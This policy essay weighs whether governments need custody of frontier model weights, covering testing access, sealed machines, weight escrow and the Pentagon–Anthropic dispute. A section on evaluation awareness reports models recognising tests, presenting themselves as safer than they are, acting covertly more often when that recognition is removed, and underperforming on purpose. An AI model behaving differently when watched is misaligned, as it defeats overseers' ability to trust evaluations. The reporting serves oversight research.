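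Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Serious concerns would go to the company's board, then to a government body if the board did not resolve them. On-site evaluators would see more trade secrets than remote evaluators, so a developer might supervise them, restrict what they take away and make them wait before joining a competitor. Nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants already accept on-site inspectors. An inspector who can ask an engineer which model the company is using, and then look at the machines, could learn more about how the company uses its models internally than an official with a copy of one model.

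### Models that recognise a test

Test results are useful only if a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some present themselves as safer and more cooperative than they are.

In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of unreleased models. In one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In some of those runs the model may have rejected the possibility or behaved the same way regardless, so the 96% figure does not measure how often recognition changed the result.

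Testers have mostly relied on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it recognizes that it is being tested, but a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Apollo reports that when Anthropic inspected the internals of Mythos Preview, it found unspoken signs of recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated recognition. A tester with only the written reasoning would have missed most of the recognition.

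The written record may also be getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If that continues, testers with Level 1 access will learn less from each new model.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring whether recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the readings linked recognition of a test to something the model did. A score of 6 or more meant a link to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with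 32–36% for three earlier models, but objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether recognition had made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of recognition.

Apollo and OpenAI did measure the effect in an older OpenAI model, o3. They edited its written reasoning and counted how often it then acted covertly.

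| Change to the model's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the thought that this was a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserting that thought | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Recognising that it was being tested therefore made o3 look considerably safer than it was. But o3 still avoided covert action about three quarters of the time when that thought was removed, so recognition explains only part of its good behaviour. The effect may be larger or smaller in newer models. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

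Järviniemi and colleagues concluded from AISI's July incident that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, though bad behaviour still counts as evidence.

A model can recognise a test from details such as an invented company or an oddly convenient password. These details would be the same on any computer, so moving the weights into a government building would not by itself make recognition less likely. Custody would help by letting the government inspect the model's internals and suppress the signs of recognition, but a developer could offer the same tools through an interface, as Apollo proposes. Neither arrangement would solve the problem, because a tester can't be certain of having found every sign.

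A model may also underperform on purpose. AISI compared ten methods for detecting this in December 2025. Here too, custody would help only by giving testers tools that a developer could provide without giving up its weights.

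## Which national-security purposes require custody

Testers would learn little more from a copy of the weights, but testing is only one thing governments want to do with a frontier model. They also want to protect their own systems from it, run it on secret material, keep it working in a crisis and sometimes keep it off the market. These purposes require different kinds of access, and an argument for custody that holds for one often fails for another.

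For each purpose, the table lists the least access that would serve it, the case that best shows this, and whether anyone new would gain custody of the model's weights.

| Purpose | Least access that suffices | Best case | New custodian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | API access with safeguards off; fine-tuning to support a claim that the model can't do something | AISI's test of Mythos Preview | No |
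| Testing safeguards | API access to the safeguards and their scores | AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | No |
| Testing against classified knowledge | Black-box access on machines cleared for the questions | NNSA's test of Claude | Only if the host had no custody before |
| Warning, and protecting the state's own systems before release | API access before release | Mythos Preview in April 2026 | No |
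| Searching for hidden behaviour | White-box tools on the developer's machines | Anthropic's inspection of its own models; outsiders still lack most of the tools | No |
| Running on a closed network | A machine that runs the model but keeps the weights sealed | Claude Gov; o3 at Los Alamos | Yes, at least for running, unless the host already had custody |
| Training further on secret data | Fine-tuning inside the closed network | No public case | Yes, at least for altering |
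| Keeping the model available | An installed copy that the developer can't switch off | Claude Gov during the 2026 dispute | The same as for running |
| Delaying or stopping a release | None | GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 | No |

### Purposes that need no copy

Governments have already measured dangerous abilities and found faults in safeguards through accounts on developers' machines. Tests with classified questions need a more secure machine, but the tester still only asks questions and reads answers. The main threat to that work has been political. After President Trump's order of 27 February 2026, NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That ruling, issued in August, set aside one of the Pentagon's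 designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. NNSA's orders may have covered the nuclear tests. If they did, the government interrupted its own testing, and a copy of the weights would not have prevented that.

The government doesn't need a copy of the weights for early warning either. Before anyone outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview, the company briefed senior officials at several American agencies. It later gave government partners access, and the NSA and NASA were deploying the model at around the same time, according to press reports that the California court cites. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) described agency heads scrambling to work out how to protect their systems with it. An API account is enough for most government software. But a model has to read code to find flaws in it, and no agency will send a weapons system's code to a company's servers, so the agency has to run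 the model on a closed network for that software.

A government needs influence over the developer to delay a release, but it doesn't need access to the model. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June 2026. At the administration's request, it instead released the model only to government-approved customers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress cites a report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the delay lasted about 12 days. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was offline for two weeks under the Commerce Department's order and came back for a small group of defenders the day OpenAI announced its limits. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the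 government negotiated the withdrawn model's return through bilateral commitments.

Custody would not have helped officials in either case. Holding a copy of a model's weights does not let a government stop the developer from selling access to the model. But the government's influence does depend on the developer keeping the weights private, because nobody can recall them once outsiders have downloaded them.

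Searching a model for hidden behaviour is a harder case, because the government may suspect the developer as well as the model. When Anthropic argued its appeal in May, its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that, remote shutdown aside, the Pentagon's remaining worry was that the company might someday put "limitations into Claude that the secretary can't detect", Courthouse News reported. With a copy of the weights, officials could look for such limits using any method they liked. But today's methods may miss a limit no matter who holds the weights, and the same tools can work through a developer's interface. Dunbar answered that the Pentagon could decline any version it couldn't test to its satisfaction. It wouldn't need the weights to do that, but it would miss out on the improvements in that version.

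The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the fear of hidden limits justified taking custody of Claude, it would justify taking custody of every supplier's model.

### Running a model on state premises

An agency can't send secret questions to a developer's servers, so it needs a machine in its own building that runs the model and keeps answering even if the developer objects to the questions. The agency can have such a machine without custody of the weights, because the machine can be set up so that no one in the building can copy the model.

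The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, but it doesn't direct them to obtain the weights.

Claude Gov already met this standard with respect to Anthropic. The California court treated it as undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The system assigned prompts risk scores but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

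Read strictly, the memorandum applies to more than the developer. A company that hosts Claude on a classified network is also a commercial entity, and its staff could presumably switch the platform off. Even Los Alamos might fail the requirement on this reading, because a private contractor manages the laboratory. But the memorandum lets agencies meet the requirement through "contractual clauses or other means", so most agencies will probably accept a promise from the host.

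A sealed machine with no remote switch would meet the agency's need most directly. The developer would load the weights, seal the machine and deliver it, and the agency could run the model for as long as the hardware lasted. An intelligence agency could probably break the seal, since researchers have defeated current enclaves with cheap parts. The seal would work better against hackers who got into the network from abroad, because they could not open the machine and attach a device to its memory. It would also make the weights much harder for an administrator to steal and sell. A developer that trusts a government's promises but not its network security would get most of the protection it wants.

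If the sealed machine relies on an enclave, it will need the key to the weights again after a power cut, because an enclave loses its temporary key whenever it stops. If the developer supplies the key to the weights each time, the developer can refuse, and so has the off switch that the memorandum forbids. The key would have to stay on the agency's side, in hardware that releases it only to the approved software.

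A key shared among several parties suits daily use even less, because it is designed to let other parties refuse access. With a two-of-three key, the government could open the model over the developer's objection if an independent party agreed, but not if both objected. That restriction may be acceptable for a backup in storage, but not for a model that officers consult every hour.

The memorandum also orders the agencies to start exchanging AI models and data across their separate secure networks. They could copy the weights onto each network, but each copy would give thieves another target. They could instead keep one copy on a single machine and let staff on each network send it questions, as Livermore and Sandia can with Venado. This would serve the same users, but it requires secure links between the networks.

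### Training on secret data

An agency can use a model with secret documents without training it on them. On a closed network, staff can include the documents in their questions without changing the weights. Further training is worthwhile when there is too much material to include that way, or when the agency wants to change how the model behaves.

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Pentagon needs military AI systems it can modify and upgrade, but that its strategy for acquiring the necessary intellectual-property rights has become conflicted. NSPM-11 lets agencies customise commercial models themselves when security or the mission rules out a standard product.

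Even when an agency needs to fine-tune a model on secret data, it need not be able to copy the original weights. One common method of fine-tuning leaves them unchanged and stores what the model learns in a much smaller add-on file. A sealed machine could take in the agency's examples, train the model internally and give the agency only the add-on. The developer could not keep a copy of that file, because it might contain secrets from the training data. There is no public case of anyone doing this with a closed frontier model, but it would not require a new kind of chip.

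The developer would lose some control over the model's behaviour, though. Anyone who chooses the training examples can train away a model's refusals, whether or not the changes go into a separate file. Developers limit what API customers may do with fine-tuning, but they would have to set limits for the agency without seeing its examples. If the developer set no limits, the agency could run and alter the model as if it had custody, but could not copy the model.

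An agency with a sealed machine could also collect unlimited answers from the model, with no log for the developer to check, and use them to train its own imitation. In NSPM-11, the government promises to help companies against distillation by adversaries, but a developer would have only its contract to stop a government customer from doing the same.

Training a model from scratch, as Los Alamos has proposed, would avoid these problems because it exposes no company's weights. But the state would have to pay for the training, and the model might be worse than one it could buy.

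### Losing a supplier

A government may lose its supplier because the company goes bankrupt, changes hands or refuses to continue. A copy already on a closed network will keep working in all three cases. In the dispute with Anthropic, the government itself decided to remove Claude.

The removal was still a large task. Before the designation, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that it would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to change the data they fed into their models, find new ways to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the replacements behaved as the military expected. Custody would let a state in this position keep using the old model during the changeover, but the state would still need to find a good replacement.

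The memorandum relies on several suppliers for replacements. *DoD's new tech deals*, from the newsletter Law4Startups, reports that the Pentagon has agreed with Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI to put their hardware and models on secret and top-secret networks. This makes the department less dependent on any one company, but it also puts several companies' weights on the same networks, where one break-in might reach all of them.

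### Escrow of weights

A government that uses a model only through an API has no installed copy to fall back on if the service ends. Buyers of ordinary software sometimes use escrow to manage this risk. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A developer could deposit a model's weights in the same way.

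No developer or government appears to have announced such an arrangement for a frontier model. The closest American measure is a section of the annual defence policy bill that directs the intelligence community to draft template contract terms on rights to technical data and on relying less on proprietary information. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* notes that agencies would not have to use those terms, but describes stronger rights as a useful hedge against dependence. Rights to data would make it easier to change suppliers, but they would not immediately provide a working model.

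The added risk of exposure depends on how the agent stores the deposit. An agent with a readable copy of the weights is a custodian, even if it has no computers to run them, and adds as much risk as any other holder. The deposit adds very little risk if the agent instead stores an encrypted file, and the developer, the government and the agent each hold one of three key shares, any two of which can decrypt it.

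The difference grows with the number of governments. Suppose again that each holder has a 5% chance of losing what it holds to theft. If five governments each had a readable deposit with a different agent, the chance of theft would be 26.5%. With split keys, it would be about 6.2%. Split keys also make the backup less dependable, because a government needs both its own share and the agent's if the developer refuses to help. If each share has a 5% chance of being unavailable, the backup fails about one time in ten.

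These figures apply only until somebody uses the deposit. Once the government and the escrow agent open it, the government has a readable model on its machines, unless they release the key only to an enclave. An escrow contract could require that, so that a government that lost its supplier could run the model but not copy or alter it.

For the deposit to work, it would also need to include the software that runs the model, and the government would need enough suitable chips and staff who had practised starting the model. The developer would have to make a new deposit for each version and delete the old one. Deposits for the Pentagon might have to meet new rules too. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* describes a security framework under American defence law that covers the AI the Pentagon acquires, including its weights.

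The contract would also have to define when the agent releases the deposit. Bankruptcy is fairly easy to establish. A sale is more ambiguous, but the contract could name the kinds of buyer that would trigger release, and the United States can already block foreign takeovers on security grounds. Refusal is the hardest to define. In February 2026 the Pentagon could have said that Anthropic was refusing to supply it, while Anthropic could have said that it was offering to continue on the terms both sides had signed. An agent would probably have waited for a court to decide, and two courts reached opposite conclusions within a month. The litigation continues, and in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

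Escrow would help an allied government least if the US government ordered a developer to cut off access, which is the situation the ally has most reason to fear. Anthropic was obeying the US government when it switched off two models in June. If the weights were deposited in the United States, the government could order the escrow agent not to release them. If they were deposited in Britain, the developer would first have had to send them abroad, which the US government could forbid. An ally could rely on either deposit only if the United States had agreed to it beforehand and kept its word.

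A model released from escrow would also become outdated quickly. AISI has found that freely downloadable models match closed ones in cyber ability within four to seven months, so an escrowed model might stay useful for about as long as an agency needs to switch suppliers. That is enough to make a split-key deposit worth considering in case the developer goes bankrupt or abandons the model, but an agency that already runs the model on its own closed network would gain very little from the deposit.

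### When a government wants control over use

A supplier's refusal may be unrelated to whether the model works. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September ruling in the Pentagon's favor, warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Testing could show a commander that a model refuses certain requests, but it would not make the model accept them.

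Sometimes the government and the supplier both want to fix a model's refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. Anthropic agreed that the agency's work was legitimate and worked with it and outside companies to provide a more suitable arrangement, so the agency didn't need to retrain the model itself.

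The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was different in kind and, according to Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, raised two separate questions: who controls a deployed system, and what that system may lawfully do. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Nguyen says the memorandum settles the first question in the government's favour by forbidding companies to disable a fielded system, but leaves open who has the authority to limit what the system may do.

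If the Pentagon had custody of Claude's weights and could alter them, it could remove the model's refusals and use it for any purpose, whatever the contract said. But it could often get the same freedom more easily by choosing another supplier. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military use, Lawfare reports. The Pentagon needs custody for this purpose only if it wants a particular company's model for a use the company rejects and no acceptable substitute exists. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act in such a case. But according to the California court, he threatened to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions, and a service need not include a copy of the weights.

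### The case for government custody

The argument from democratic authority has the clearest supporters. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. The institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that only officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights its wars. On this view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that the military needs "full access" to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk.

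Neither explicitly demands the weights, but their argument can lead to that demand. Contracts expire, hosts can change their minds, and a developer can stop delivering new versions. An official who believes that no private company should be able to affect a military operation may conclude that the state should have a copy it can run and change on its own.

A similar argument for custody is that a commander in a crisis should not lose time asking a company for permission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of their two red lines. If that is accurate, it is a serious objection to the contract term but a weaker argument for custody, because Anthropic could not have blocked the installed model while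 the commander waited. The contract would have caused the delay, and a government that had its own copy and had signed the same contract would still have been in breach if it had not called.

Others argue from how powerful the technology may become. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a hedge fund, thinks governments will inevitably seek control once AI has vastly superhuman abilities and could destroy whole countries, according to the newsletter Control Plane. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses a national project to build such systems and finds that security at leading laboratories is far too weak to stop a determined attack by a hostile state. If the weights were as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal, leaving them with a poorly protected company would be hard to justify.

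This is the strongest argument for custody, but it supports moving the weights into government hands rather than giving the government an extra copy. A second copy in a secure government facility would leave the first in the poorly protected laboratory. To gain the security benefit, the government would have to take over the developer's copies or put the whole company behind government defences, and either would change who can use AI in the rest of the economy. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* doubts that Mythos shows that full nationalisation is imminent, but expects custody and coordination with government to become central to how companies release such models.

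A copy of the weights would also make the government independent of its supplier only until it wanted a newer model. Nguyen describes the United States as a large customer of a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

### The case against government custody

The risk of theft is mainly an objection to giving governments copies of the weights. RAND's advice to keep weights on few systems applies to ministries as much as to companies, and each government that receives a readable copy makes it harder to refuse the next. NSPM-11 offers an alternative if a government is worried about weak security at the laboratories. It orders agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and strengthening data centres. This would make the developer's copy safer without creating another.

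OpenAI has also argued for building up the government's ability to test models. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal rules proposes strengthening CAISI as the government's leading institution for this work, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its weights, but it doesn't oppose every transfer, since it delivered o3 to Los Alamos.

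The objection about restraint applies mainly to altering a model. On a closed network, Anthropic could still influence the Pentagon only through the contract, the behaviour it had trained into Claude and its ability to withhold the next version. A government that could retrain the model would remove the trained behaviour, which is the only one of the three that works during use without outsiders knowing what the user asked.

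Whether this loss matters depends on what other restraints there are. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who writes alongside Nguyen, supports making commanders accountable for how they use AI, but doubts that people will trust the current White House to carry out that policy. The privacy group EPIC is blunter, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

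Defenders of the government can fairly reply that nobody elected Anthropic. A company can also be wrong about what is dangerous, or change its limits when it needs money. Because a company's refusals are a poor substitute for law, Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits, including a legal guarantee against unlawful domestic surveillance. If Congress did so and the courts enforced those limits, the country would lose much less when a company lost the power to refuse. Until then, a developer's training of its model and its freedom to decline requests are among the few restraints on military AI that the executive branch can't remove by itself. Giving the executive branch a copy of the model that it could alter would weaken both.

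Both objections are much weaker against a sealed machine on government premises. Such a machine adds some risk of theft, and the developer loses sight of how the agency uses the model. But an ordinary thief can't easily copy the weights, and the agency can't readily retrain them. A sealed machine should therefore be enough for a government that wants only to ask secret questions and be sure of getting an answer, and a developer willing to work with that government has little reason to refuse one.
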